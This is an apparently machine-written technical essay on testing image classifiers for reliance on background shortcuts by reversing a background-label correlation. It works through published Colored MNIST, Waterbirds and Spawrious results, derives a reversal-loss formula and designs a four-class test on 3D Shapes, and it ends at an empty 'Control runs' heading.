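# Measuring shortcut reliance in image classifiers by reversing a background-label correlation

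## Shortcuts and the reversal test

An image classifier learns to sort pictures into a fixed set of classes from examples labelled by people. If most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, it can reach the right label from the ground alone, ignoring the animal. To check for this with the reversal test, a tester trains the classifier on pictures in which background and label go together, then measures how far accuracy falls on pictures with the pairing swapped. The same design works for other properties, such as an object's colour or its position in the frame, and position is the simplest case.

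In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) made 4,000 pictures of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. They put each star at a random spot in the top right or bottom left quarter, and each moon at a random spot in one of the other two quarters. They trained a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer, and it classified the training pictures with 100% accuracy. They then tested it on 2,000 new pictures in which either shape could appear anywhere, and it got 51.0% right, about chance level. A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, scored 100% on both the training and test pictures.

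The first network could do so well in training without recognising a star, because comparing white pixel counts is enough to label every training picture correctly. The sign of the difference between the total for the top right and bottom left quarters and the total for the other two gives the label.

A cue is any property of an image that a classifier could use to predict the label. Position and shape are both cues in this experiment. Shape is the core cue, the one the designers want the model to use. Position takes the place of the usual background cue, a property of the surroundings that the tester makes correlate with the label. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution (the population of images from which the training examples come) but fails where the designers want the task solved. The literature also uses the terms spurious correlation, confounder and Clever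 Hans behaviour. The last is named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats all these terms as names for one underlying problem.

Researchers normally test a classifier on a random part of the data that they set aside before training, but this test would have missed the shortcut. In the star-and-moon data, every star in the held-out pictures is still in a star quarter. The position rule and the shape rule therefore give the same answer on all of these pictures, and a larger test set of the same kind would not help. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They found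 that even procedures identical except for the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training, can produce models with different shortcuts.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that a third rule also fits the training pictures. The moons are smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels works too. Scattering the shapes over the canvas does not change their size, so a network that measured only white area would also have scored 100%, as the convolutional network did. The test therefore rules out position as the rule that network used, but does not show whether it used shape or size. Distinguishing between those two would require a further test with random sizes.

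A convolutional network can take the position shortcut, although Geirhos and colleagues say in a footnote that its design rules this out. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) placed identical image patches in the top left or bottom right of a picture and trained a network with a single convolutional layer to tell the two cases apart. The network did so perfectly, even though its last step, a pooling step, kept only the highest filter response from anywhere in the image. It could do this because a filter can learn a response that falls outside the picture at one edge and inside it at another. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) also reports that position information survives this kind of pooling. Convolution makes position harder to use, but a test is needed to show that a particular network did not use it.

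### The recipe

The reversal test has five steps.

1. Choose the label and a background property with at least as many values as there are classes.
2. Assign one background to each class, and make training images in which a chosen share have the background that belongs to their class. This share is the match rate.
3. Train the classifier in the ordinary way.
4. Make new test images with the pairing inverted. With two classes, a match rate of 90% becomes 10%.
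5. Compare the accuracy on these with the accuracy on new images at the training match rate.

The difference between the two accuracies is the reversal loss.

In a dataset of cows and camels with a match rate of 90%, 90 out of 100 cow pictures show grass and 10 show sand, and the camels are the other way round. A cow on grass is an aligned image, because grass usually appears with cows. A cow on sand is a conflict image, because sand usually appears with a different class, camels. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, call the two kinds bias-aligned and bias-conflicting. A cow on snow is neither, because snow is unusual for cows but isn't associated with camels. Papers don't always make this distinction strictly. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) gives a frog at a beach as a conflicting example when most training frogs are in swamps,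 but it is a conflict image in the sense used here only if some other class usually appears at beaches.

A classifier that used only the ground would score 90% on an ordinary test set of these cows and camels and 10% on the inverted one. The 90% average might satisfy its makers, even though it hides the shortcut. At this match rate, a tester could still detect the shortcut with the ordinary test set by scoring the few cows on sand separately. At a match rate of 100%, as with the stars and moons, the ordinary test set has no conflict images, so the tester has to make some.

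In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) ran a test of this form on handwritten digits, using colour instead of background. The two classes were the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that no rule based on the digit alone could be right more than 75% of the time, and coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set.

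The network scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing, as happens when a model follows a cue that now points to the wrong label. A colour-only rule would have scored 10%, so the network departed from the colour on some images, but not many. Arjovsky and colleagues trained the same kind of network on grey versions of the digits, and it scored 73.0% on the test set. The digits therefore held enough information for a score some 56 points higher than the network reached with both digit and colour available.

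With two classes, a model that misclassifies a conflict image always chooses the class associated with the background, but with ten classes it may choose an unrelated one. A model's following rate is the share of conflict images that it assigns to the class associated with the background. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses the same measure for models that turn a spoken or written instruction and a camera view into robot movement. The training data pair each instruction with an irrelevant visual cue, and the test swaps these pairings. It records how often the robot completes the instructed task and, separately, how often it attempts the task associated with the cue, because a robot can also fail by attempting the instructed task without completing it.

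### Randomising, reversing and removing a cue

Geirhos and colleagues did not reverse the positions of their stars and moons. They randomised them, which is a different operation and gives a different score. A tester can do three things to a cue at test time:

- randomise it, so that it no longer has any relation to the label;
- reverse it, so that it points to the wrong class;
- remove it, so that it is absent or the same in every image.

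For the stars and moons, reversing the correlation would mean putting all the stars in the moon quarters and all the moons in the star quarters. Every shape has a position, but placing them all in the centre of the canvas would make position useless for telling stars from moons. The scores below follow from the rules, for a test set with equal numbers of stars and moons.

| Position at test time | Network that uses position alone | Network that uses shape alone |
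|---|---|---|
| Paired as in training | 100% | 100% |
| Randomised | 50% | 100% |
| Reversed | 0% | 100% |
| Removed | 50% | 100% |

The two scores of 50% have different causes. When positions are random, half the shapes land in their own quarters by chance, and the position-only network gets only those right. When every shape is in the centre, the network always gives the same answer because the position never changes, so it gets all of one class right and all of the other wrong.

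Neither score alone is good evidence that a network follows position. A network that had learned nothing would also score 50%. If the tester moved every shape to the centre, a network that recognised stars only in places where it had seen them before, and guessed elsewhere, might score 50% too. A score near zero after reversal is much stronger evidence, because a network has to use position to be wrong so consistently.

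The 51.0% result suggests that the network would have scored close to zero on a fully reversed set. About half of the randomised pictures must have had their shape in one of its training quarters. The network presumably got nearly all of these right, because they resemble the training pictures, so it must have got only about 2% of the others right to score 51.0% overall. This estimate is rough, since some shapes will have fallen across the line between two quarters. A tester who randomises a cue can get most of the information a reversal test would give by scoring aligned and conflict images separately.

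The score of a model that relies only on the shortcut also depends on the number of classes. Nam and colleagues build a test set with equal numbers of every pairing of class and cue, which they call unbiased. With ten digits and ten colours, only a tenth of this set is aligned, so a model that used colour alone would score 10%. They then remove the aligned images, leaving only conflict images, on which the same model would score zero.

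Removing the cue, rather than reversing it, tests whether the model can classify images without it. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes a 2019 experiment in which each training image of a handwritten digit had one extra pixel whose location indicated the class. When the pixel was removed at test time, accuracy dropped from 100% to 13%. Guessing among ten digits would give 10%, so the network had learned almost nothing usable about the digits themselves.

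Using reversal and removal together can also distinguish a model that relies on one cue from a model that has learned both. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, trained people and convolutional networks to classify artificial figures in which shape and a second cue, such as the colour of one segment, each predicted the class. They tested with both cues intact, with the second cue swapped between classes, with shape alone and with the second cue alone. A learner that uses only shape should do well on the first three tests and badly on the last. One that uses only the second cue should do well only when both cues are intact or when the second cue appears alone. One that has learned both should do well on every test except the swapped figures, where the cues conflict and its score should be intermediate. An intermediate score after reversal can therefore mean that the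 model uses both cues, but the reversed set alone would not make this clear.

### Which cue is the shortcut

Shape and position both predict the label perfectly in the 4,000 training pictures, so nothing in the pictures makes shape the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Someone could use the same pictures to train a program to report which quarters of the canvas an object was in, if they happened to have only stars for one answer and only moons for the other. Position would then be the core cue, and a network that relied on shape would have taken the shortcut.

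Nam and colleagues swapped the target and the accompanying cue using images of coloured digits. When the digit was the target and colour was the cue, a network trained on the correlated images scored 50.3% on the unbiased test set, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on images without the correlation. When colour was the target and the digit was the cue, the scores were 99.97% and 100%. The correlation between digit and colour was present in both cases, but it substantially reduced accuracy only when the digit was the target.

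Whether a background counts as a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of telling landbirds from waterbirds, where water behind the bird is normally the shortcut. The survey notes that if the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance would be the spurious one. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) describe a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It shows a person posing with a catch and is labelled "tench", a kind of fish. ImageNet has no class for "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant, though the photographer may have considered the person relevant too.

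The clearest case is when two cues predict the training labels equally well, but a cue can also count as a shortcut when it predicts them better than the intended cue does. In the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, colour predicted the training labels better than the digit did, so a network that ignored colour scored lower in training. They still counted colour as the spurious cue because its relation to the label changed from one set of images to another, while the digit's did not.

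This makes a purely statistical definition hard to give. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label and that occurs with more than one class. Position in the star-and-moon training set fails both conditions, since each quarter holds only one shape. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects to the definition because a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. The objection seems right, at least for a reversal test, where the tester often sets the match rate at 100% on purpose. In May 2026, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* still described the field as having no unified formal definition.

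Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition of spurious correlation. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it does not generalise beyond the training data, but the papers rarely specified which other data. A reversal test does specify this, down to the match rate. The designers then decide whether the inverted images matter, since a classifier intended only for places where cows stand on grass and camels on sand would never receive such images.

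## What the accuracy loss measures, worked out in numbers

A tester who knows a classifier's accuracy on aligned images and on conflict images can work out its accuracy on any mixture of the two. If a share m of the images is aligned, then:

accuracy at match rate m = m × aligned accuracy + (1 − m) × conflict accuracy

The reversal loss is the difference between two such accuracies, and it simplifies to:

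reversal loss = (training match rate − test match rate) × (aligned accuracy − conflict accuracy)

The accuracy loss is the aligned-conflict gap multiplied by the change in match rate. The gap is the difference between accuracy on aligned images and accuracy on conflict images, and it depends on the trained model. The tester chooses the change in match rate. Going from 90% to 10% is a change of 0.8, so the loss is four fifths of the gap.

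The table applies this to three imaginary two-class models. One uses only the background. Another uses only the core cue, which gives the right answer 75% of the time. The third, the mixed model, uses both.

| Model | Aligned images | Conflict images | Match rate 90% | Match rate 50% | Match rate 10% | Reversal loss (90% to 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 80 points |
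| Core cue only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| Mixed | 95% | 55% | 91% | 75% | 59% | 32 points |

The mixed model has the best score on an ordinary test set, and the reversed set shows how much of that score depends on the background. On a balanced set, with equal numbers of aligned and conflict images, it scores 75%, the same as the model that ignores the background. That average hides the fact that the mixed model gets 95% on aligned images and 55% on conflict images, while the other model gets 75% on both. If a tester reports accuracy on the balanced set by group, readers can calculate the reversal loss for any pair of match rates.

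With two classes, the gap also measures reliance fairly directly. The mixed model labels 95% of cows on grass "cow", but only 55% of cows on sand. It labels 45% of camels on grass "cow", and 5% of camels on sand. In both cases, replacing sand with grass adds 40 points to the share of "cow" answers, which equals the gap. This holds only if nothing else differs between the grass and sand pictures.

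### Why a loss needs its match rates

The mixed model would lose 16 points if the tester lowered the match rate from 90% to 50%, and 40 points if the tester lowered it from 100% to 0%. A model that used only the background would lose 20 points if the match rate fell from 60% to 40%, which is less than the mixed model's 32. Comparing the losses without the match rates would therefore make the background-only model appear to rely less on the background than the mixed model.

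Published results show the same effect. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) trained ordinary networks on the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues at four match rates. The last column below is calculated from their scores, on the assumption that each test exactly inverted the training match rate.

| Match rate in training | Accuracy with the training pairing | Accuracy after reversal | Reversal loss | Implied gap |
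|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 0.6 points | not defined |
| 70% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 7.1 points | 18 points |
| 90% | 83.2% | 27.3% | 55.9 points | 70 points |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 100 points |

The score of 0% in the bottom row fits that assumption, since a network that followed the colour would have scored 10% if a tenth of the test images had been aligned. As the match rate rose from 70% to 90%, the loss grew about eightfold but the gap only about fourfold. The remaining factor of about two came from the change in match rate, which doubled.

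An ordinary test set gives an imprecise estimate of the gap because it contains few conflict images. At a match rate of 90%, only 100 of 1,000 test images are conflict images. If the true conflict accuracy is 55%, an estimate from those 100 images has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with about 2 points for the 500 conflict images in a balanced set of the same size. Giving each conflict image nine times the weight of an aligned one balances the ordinary set but does not add information. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use weights of this kind in training and note that the resulting estimates vary a lot from sample to sample.

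### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation assumes that reversing the background-label correlation changes only how many images of each kind the set contains. For example, a cow on sand in the reversed set must be the same sort of picture as one in the training set.

Makar and colleagues state this assumption formally. They consider the family of all image distributions that differ only in how often each background appears with each label. The class proportions stay the same, and so does how object and background together produce an image. A model that does not use the background has the same expected error on every distribution in this family. If the assumption holds, any accuracy loss too large to be sampling error shows that the background affects the model's answers. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) starts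 from the same assumption.

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of change a correlation shift: the training and test images contain the same properties, but their relation to the label differs. In a diversity shift, some properties occur in only one of the two sets. The paper's measure of correlation shift adds up, for each background, how much the probability of each label changes between training and test, then weights that sum by how common the background is in both sets. The size of the shift is half the total over all backgrounds. For cows and camels going from 90% to 10%, it is exactly 0.8, the number that multiplies the gap in the formula for reversal loss. Putting the cows on snow would add a diversity shift, which that formula doesn't cover.

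With more than two classes, the accuracy loss can also depend on which wrong backgrounds are used, because conflict accuracy is an average over those particular backgrounds. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built *Spawrious*, a set of about 152,000 computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of place. In one group of tests, each breed has its own usual background in training and appears against a different one at test time. An ordinarily trained network scored 77.5%, 76.6% and 71.3% on three versions that differ in which breeds go with which places. Lynch and colleagues offer no theoretical explanation for the spread.

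The published list of pairings for the version that gave 76.6% also shows how easily a diversity shift gets into a reversal test. The corgis in its test set are not conflict images, because they stand in snow, which no training picture in that version contains.

### Scores below chance

If the conflict images contain as many cows as camels, a model that guesses or always gives the same answer will get about half of them right, so confusion alone can lower accuracy only to about 50%.

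A model that consistently scores below 50% must be using information about the class the wrong way round. Swapping its two answers would turn a score of 10% into 90%. Its predictions must therefore depend on at least one cue that the tester inverted, which still indicates the class in the reversed images but with the opposite meaning.

A model that guesses at random can score slightly below 50% by luck. With 1,000 images, the standard deviation of its score is 1.6 points, so 45% would be very unlikely and 17% virtually impossible. Below-chance accuracy is best assessed on the conflict images alone, because the aligned images in the reversed set can raise the overall score to 50% or more. At a match rate of 10%, for example, a model with 95% accuracy on aligned images and 45% on conflict images scores exactly 50% overall.

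A model can score above chance and still rely on the shortcut. The mixed model in the table has a conflict accuracy of 55% despite a gap of 40 points. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that models given ordinary training on medical data scored worse than chance when the reversed correlation was extreme.

Below-chance accuracy also does not identify the cue. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a brain-imaging experiment in which nobody meant to reverse anything. The experiment has two conditions, A and B, and four runs, each of which presents both conditions once. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, so that the order cannot favour either condition. Suppose the scanner reads 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial, whatever the condition. A and B then do not differ,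 and a classifier should score 50%.

The classifier scores 0% when it is trained on three runs and tested on the fourth, with each run held out in turn. If the held-out run has A first, the three training runs contain one with A first and two with B first. The average training reading is 16.7 for A and 13.3 for B, so the classifier learns that low readings mean B. In the held-out run, the low reading belongs to A. Order was balanced over the whole experiment, but removing one run created a correlation in the training data that the held-out run always reversed.

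A researcher who saw only the 0% might have concluded that the classifier had found a real difference between the conditions and was using it backwards. Similarly, if the photographs of cows on grass also tended to be brighter, replacing them with photographs of cows on sand would reverse brightness along with background. A below-chance score would then show that the model used the background, the brightness or both.

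Görgen and colleagues suggest running the same analysis on each design variable separately. In their example, a classifier given only the trial number also scores 0%, which identifies the cause. A tester whose images have recorded properties, such as brightness or camera angle, could similarly train a simple classifier on each property and check which classifiers also fall below chance on the reversed set.

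Görgen and colleagues also list other causes of below-chance results. If the classes are equally common and the analysis holds out one example at a time, a classifier that always predicts the most common class in its training data will be wrong every time, because holding out an example makes its class less common in that data. Some unusual datasets produce below-chance scores with many kinds of classifier, and an unsuitable significance test can make random variation look meaningful. Separate training and test sets with equal numbers of each class prevent the first problem but not the others.

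### Following the background or failing to recognise the object

A score above chance but below the training accuracy is harder to interpret. With two classes, the rate at which the model predicts the class associated with the background is 100% minus the conflict accuracy, so we can't use it to determine why the model was wrong.

The mixed model's 55% accuracy could have very different causes. The model might recognise the animal in 55% of conflict images and follow the background in the other 45%. Or it might recognise the animal in only 10% and guess in the other 90%, because few of its training images showed cows on sand. Half of those guesses would be right, so the total would again be 55%.

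With more classes, we can tell these cases apart. For example, with four classes and a conflict accuracy of 40%, the classifier gets 60% of the images wrong.

| Answer on conflict images | If the errors come from confusion | If the errors come from following |
|---|---|---|
| The correct class | 40% | 40% |
| The class that goes with the background | 20% | 60% |
| Each of the other two classes | 20% | 0% |

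Real results will usually fall in between. If 40% of the answers are the background's class and each of the other two wrong classes gets 10%, the background's class gets 30 points more than we would expect from confusion alone.

Lynch and colleagues chose four breeds partly to make accidentally correct answers less common, and they examined which breeds an ordinarily trained network confused. In the hardest version described above, the test dachshunds stand in snow, the usual background for labradors in training. The network's most common error was labeling these dachshunds as labradors. It also labeled a bulldog in the mountains, where the training dachshunds usually appeared, as a dachshund.

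This is good evidence that the network follows the background, but it isn't conclusive, because the test shows each breed against only one background. A network that tended to mistake dachshunds for labradors on any background would produce the same large number. The table above was calculated as if errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, but with dog breeds they probably aren't. Showing the same dachshunds against several backgrounds would distinguish the two explanations, because if the network is following the background, its most common wrong answer should change with it.

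Even with two classes, a neutral background helps distinguish reliance on the background from a general weakness in unfamiliar settings. A model that relies on the background should do better on cows in snow than on cows on sand, because snow is not associated with camels. If any unfamiliar setting lowers the model's accuracy, it should do about as badly on both.

### When the background is the better guide

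Sometimes even the best possible classifier for the training data would have a large loss, so a large loss does not always indicate a fault in the training method. The standard example is Colored MNIST, the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues. The digit gives the right label 75% of the time. Suppose the colour does so 90% of the time.

Out of 1,000 training pictures, the colour is right in 900. The digit is also right in 675 of these and wrong in 225. In the 100 pictures where the colour is wrong, the digit is right in 75 and wrong in 25. The two cues disagree in 300 pictures (225 plus 75), and the colour is right in 225 of them. The most accurate classifier for this training set therefore follows the colour whenever the cues disagree. When they agree, following either one gives the same answer. This classifier gives the same answers as one that ignores the digit, and its accuracy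 falls from 90% to 10% after reversal.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, worked this out for a version of the problem in which the input is two numbers, one for the digit and one for the colour. They used the original pair of training sets, where the colour is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The best predictor for those sets follows the colour whenever it disagrees with the digit, and is wrong 90% of the time once the colours are reversed.

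In the reversed set that Arjovsky and colleagues used in 2019, a tenth of the images are aligned. Their network scored 17.1% on this set, so its accuracy on the conflict images was between about 8% (if it got every aligned image right) and 19% (if it got none right). It must have followed the colour on at least 81% of the conflict images. They also trained a second network with a penalty meant to discourage it from using cues whose relation to the label differs between the two training sets. That network scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the reversed set. Compared with the first network, its accuracy was about 17 points lower in training and about 50 points higher on the reversed set.

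Later scores for ordinary training on much the same test vary widely. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) reports 10.0% when the researchers chose the training settings by accuracy on images held out from the training sets, the same score a classifier using only colour would get. The score was 30.0% when they chose the settings using images from the reversed set. The researchers also trained on a pair of sets in which colour was right 90% and 10% of the time, so it was no help over the two sets combined. Ordinary training then scored 73.2% on a third set, close to the 75% possible using the digit alone. With the same training method, the network used the digit once colour was no longer the better guide.

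A network's loss can be judged against the loss of the best classifier. In the results of Pal and colleagues at a match rate of 70%, the colour was a worse guide than the digit, so the best classifier would have followed the digit and lost nothing. The network lost 7.1 points. At 90%, the best classifier would have lost 80 points and the network lost 55.9. The network therefore used the colour more than the best classifier would have at 70%, where its loss was small, and less at 90%, where its loss was large.

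Many image sets have no random label flips, so a clearly visible object fully determines the label. At any match rate below 100%, the best classifier ignores the background and has no reversal loss. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows that ordinary training can still lead to a shortcut in a simple linear problem of this kind. It attributes this to a preference for large margins, meaning scores far from the boundary between the classes. Models that give every example the same margin use only the core cue. A reversal loss on such data is a departure from the best classifier, and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this departure a shortcut bias. At a match rate of 100%, there is no longer a single best classifier to compare against, because following the object and following the background are equally good.

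### When a model uses the background but loses nothing

Accuracy counts only the class with the highest score, so it misses any effect of the background that is too weak to change the answer. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which the digit is right 90% of the time and the colour 80% and 75% of the time in the two training sets. The ordinary predictor always picks the class the digit indicates, so its accuracy stays at 90% after the colour correlation is reversed. But the colour still affects its output, which is on a scale from −1 to 1, where the sign gives the class. The output is 0.94 when both cues point to the positive class and 0.45 when only the digit does. The average loss, defined as half the squared difference between output and label, rises from about 0.15 to about 0.3 after the reversal. A tester who recorded the scores as well as the answers would notice this increase.

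A network may also rely on the background only when the object is hard to see. Such a network might recognise the animal in every clear picture and go by the ground in every unclear one. If all the test pictures are clear, its reversal loss is zero. If 5% are unclear, its conflict accuracy is 95%, and its overall accuracy falls by 4 points when the share of pictures with matching backgrounds drops from 90% to 10%. If fog or distance obscures 40% of the animals, the loss is 32 points. A test set of large, centred objects can therefore miss a dependence that matters a great deal in use.

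A model that loses no accuracy may also be using neither the background nor the object. The network that classified stars and moons correctly wherever they appeared could have been relying on their size. In photographs, the cue might be a watermark, the camera angle or a frequency shortcut (a regularity in the coarse or fine patterns of an image). If the tester leaves such a cue paired with the label, the model will be as accurate on the reversed set as it was before.

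Two effects of the background can also cancel out. Sand makes the classifier more likely to answer "camel", but it also makes a sand-coloured camel harder to see. If the first effect raises accuracy on aligned images by as much as the second lowers it, the gap will be zero even though the background affects many individual answers. Scoring each of the four combinations of animal and background separately would make this easier to spot, because camouflage should affect the camels more than the cows.

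### When the loss overstates the role of the background

At a match rate of 100%, the training set contains no cows on sand. Makar and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every combination of label and background can occur in training. Without that assumption, a drop in accuracy may be partly due to the combination being new to the network. For example, the network might detect cows as brown shapes against green and miss a brown shape against yellow. That is a real weakness, but a different one from treating sand as a sign of a camel.

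Editing can similarly distort the accuracy loss. Testers often make conflict images by cutting out an object and pasting it onto a new background, which leaves hard edges and mismatched lighting. Suppose a model scores 95% on unedited aligned photographs and 70% on pasted conflict images, a loss of 25 points. If it scores 85% on cows cut out and pasted onto other pictures of grass, 10 of those points come from the pasting. Comparing pasted aligned images with pasted conflict images removes that effect and gives a loss of 15 points.

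A cue that changes along with the background also adds to the accuracy loss. Brightness was an earlier example, and in photographs of animals the time of day or the size of the herd could have the same effect. Reversing the pairing of background and label also reverses the pairing of these cues with the label, so the loss is the combined effect of the background and the cues.

Unequal class sizes distort some measures more than others. Waterbirds is a widely used set of bird photographs on land and water backgrounds. The training version used by Pal and colleagues has 3,498 landbirds but only 1,057 waterbirds. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the landbird majority became another shortcut in this dataset. A network biased towards "landbird" in uncertain cases will do worse on waterbirds against either background, and worst on waterbirds over land, where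 the background also favours "landbird". Worst-group accuracy combines the two effects. The aligned-conflict gap is less affected if both classes count equally, because a constant bias towards one class changes aligned and conflict accuracy by about the same amount.

Finally, wrong labels in the training data can lower accuracy after a shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained many networks on Colored MNIST until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, then tested them on images in which colour was less closely tied to the label. Networks that did better on the training distribution also did better on the shifted images when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on them when many were wrong. More than 400 networks trained on satellite photographs showed the same reversal when half the labels were noisy and the networks had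 memorised them, but not when training stopped before they did so. Two networks trained on the same pictures with the same match rate can therefore have different accuracy losses partly because one has memorised more of the wrong labels.

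## Building the test from 3D Shapes

A tester can avoid several of these complications by using computer-generated images, because the program that draws them sets each property separately. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) provides a collection of such images. Each shows one object on a floor in front of a wall, and they vary in six factors: 10 floor hues, 10 wall hues, 10 object hues, 8 sizes, 4 shapes (cube, cylinder, sphere and capsule) and 15 viewing angles. Every combination appears exactly once, which makes 480,000 images.

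Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, used the images to study networks that learn, without labels, to describe an image with a short list of numbers. They wanted a disentangled description, in which each number responds to only one factor, such as wall hue. To score a network, they held one factor fixed, varied all the others at random and checked which number varied least. In a disentangled description, the same number varies least whenever a given factor is held fixed. Both this scoring and a reversal test need images in which any one factor can stay the same while the rest change.

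"Disentangling by Factorising" compared two methods that learn without labels, β-VAE and FactorVAE, on 3D Shapes. The best runs of both got a perfect score, but across many random seeds both struggled to separate shape from size. A classifier learns from labels, so it may not have this difficulty, but it is still worth checking that a network can learn the shapes before attributing its errors to the wall color.

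3D Shapes contains every shape in front of every wall colour, with the same range of sizes, angles and other colours, so a tester can get conflict images without cutting and pasting. The tester sets the correlation by choosing which images to include, and can choose them so that only the frequencies of the pairings change, as the formula for reversal loss assumes.

### A worked example

In this example, the label is the shape and the background cue is the wall hue. There are four classes and ten wall hues, so the tester picks four hues that are easy to tell apart. The hue values are cyclic, as Tonnaer notes in a thesis, so the lowest and highest are neighbours. The first, fourth, sixth and ninth values (roughly red, green, cyan and purple) are at least two steps apart around the cycle. Cubes get red walls, cylinders green, spheres cyan and capsules purple.

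Each pairing of a shape and a wall hue has 10 × 10 × 8 × 15 = 12,000 images, one for every combination of floor hue, object hue, size and angle. The sixteen pairings together have 192,000 images. We call each combination a scene, so every scene exists in sixteen versions, one for each pairing. The test takes four steps.

1. Split the scenes at random into 9,600 for training and 2,400 for testing.
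2. For each shape, shuffle the training scenes. Give the first 9,120 the shape's own wall hue and divide the other 480 equally among the three wrong hues.
3. Train the classifier on the resulting 38,400 images.
4. Test it on all sixteen versions of the 2,400 test scenes, which is another 38,400 images, and record the accuracy for each pairing separately.

The training set then has these numbers of images:

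| Shape | Red wall | Green wall | Cyan wall | Purple wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 9,120 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Cylinder | 160 | 9,120 | 160 | 160 |
| Sphere | 160 | 160 | 9,120 | 160 |
| Capsule | 160 | 160 | 160 | 9,120 |

The match rate is 9,120 out of 9,600, or 95%. Each row and column adds up to 9,600, so all shapes are equally common, and so are all wall hues.

The shuffling in step 2 prevents an accidental second correlation. Floor hue is the first of the six factors listed in *3D Shapes Dataset*, notebook.community's copy of the code for loading the images. Without shuffling, the last 480 training scenes would all have the same floor hue, and the conflict images would all share one floor hue.

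Another easy mistake is to draw the remaining 5% from all four hues instead of the three wrong ones. A quarter of those draws would match the shape's own hue, raising the match rate from 95% to 96.25%. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) avoids this in images with coloured borders by giving each training image its class's colour with a set probability and a random incorrect colour otherwise.

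The tester can calculate the score at any match rate from the sixteen accuracies. Suppose a network gets 99% of the aligned images and 70% of the conflict images right. It would score 97.6% at a match rate of 95% and 71.5% at 5%, a reversal loss of about 26 points. Because none of the labels are wrong, the best classifier would have no reversal loss, so all 26 points are the network's own error.

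### Two ways to reverse four classes

With two classes, each has only one wrong background, but with four shapes, each has three wrong hues, so the tester has to choose how to assign them. A fixed swap gives every image of a shape the hue of one particular other shape. For example, cubes might get green walls, cylinders cyan, spheres purple and capsules red. The alternative is to pick one of the other three shapes' hues at random for each image.

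If all the test images are conflict images, a classifier that uses only the wall will score 0% whether the wall hues follow a fixed swap or are random wrong hues. The two sets differ in how much information about the shape remains in the wall. After a fixed swap, anyone who knew the new pairing could name every shape from the wall alone. With random wrong hues, a red wall means only that the object is not a cube, and the best guess from the wall would be right a third of the time. This difference matters if someone later trains the network on the reversed images, because after a fixed swap it could learn a new wall rule instead of the shapes.

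The choice can also change the accuracy of a network that uses both cues. Suppose a network gets 80% of cylinders right in front of red or cyan walls but only 20% in front of purple ones, because purple is paired with capsules in training and a capsule looks much like a cylinder. The network will score 20% on cylinders if the swap gives them purple walls, 80% if it gives them red walls, and 60% if they get random wrong hues. The three versions of the dog-breed test by Lynch and colleagues were fixed swaps, and part of the spread in their scores may have come from an effect like this.

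Nine fixed swaps give every shape a wrong hue. Each wrong pairing occurs in three of them, so the accuracy with random wrong hues is the average over all nine. That makes random wrong hues the better choice for a single summary figure. Using them also tests each shape against three wrong backgrounds, which helps to distinguish relying on wall hue from confusing two shapes. A fixed swap is more useful for finding the worst case. A tester who has recorded all sixteen accuracies can work out both the average and the worst case.

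With four classes, a quarter of the images would match by chance if wall hue had no relation to shape. A test set with a match rate of 25% is therefore randomised, and the correlation is reversed only when the rate is below 25%.

### Control runs

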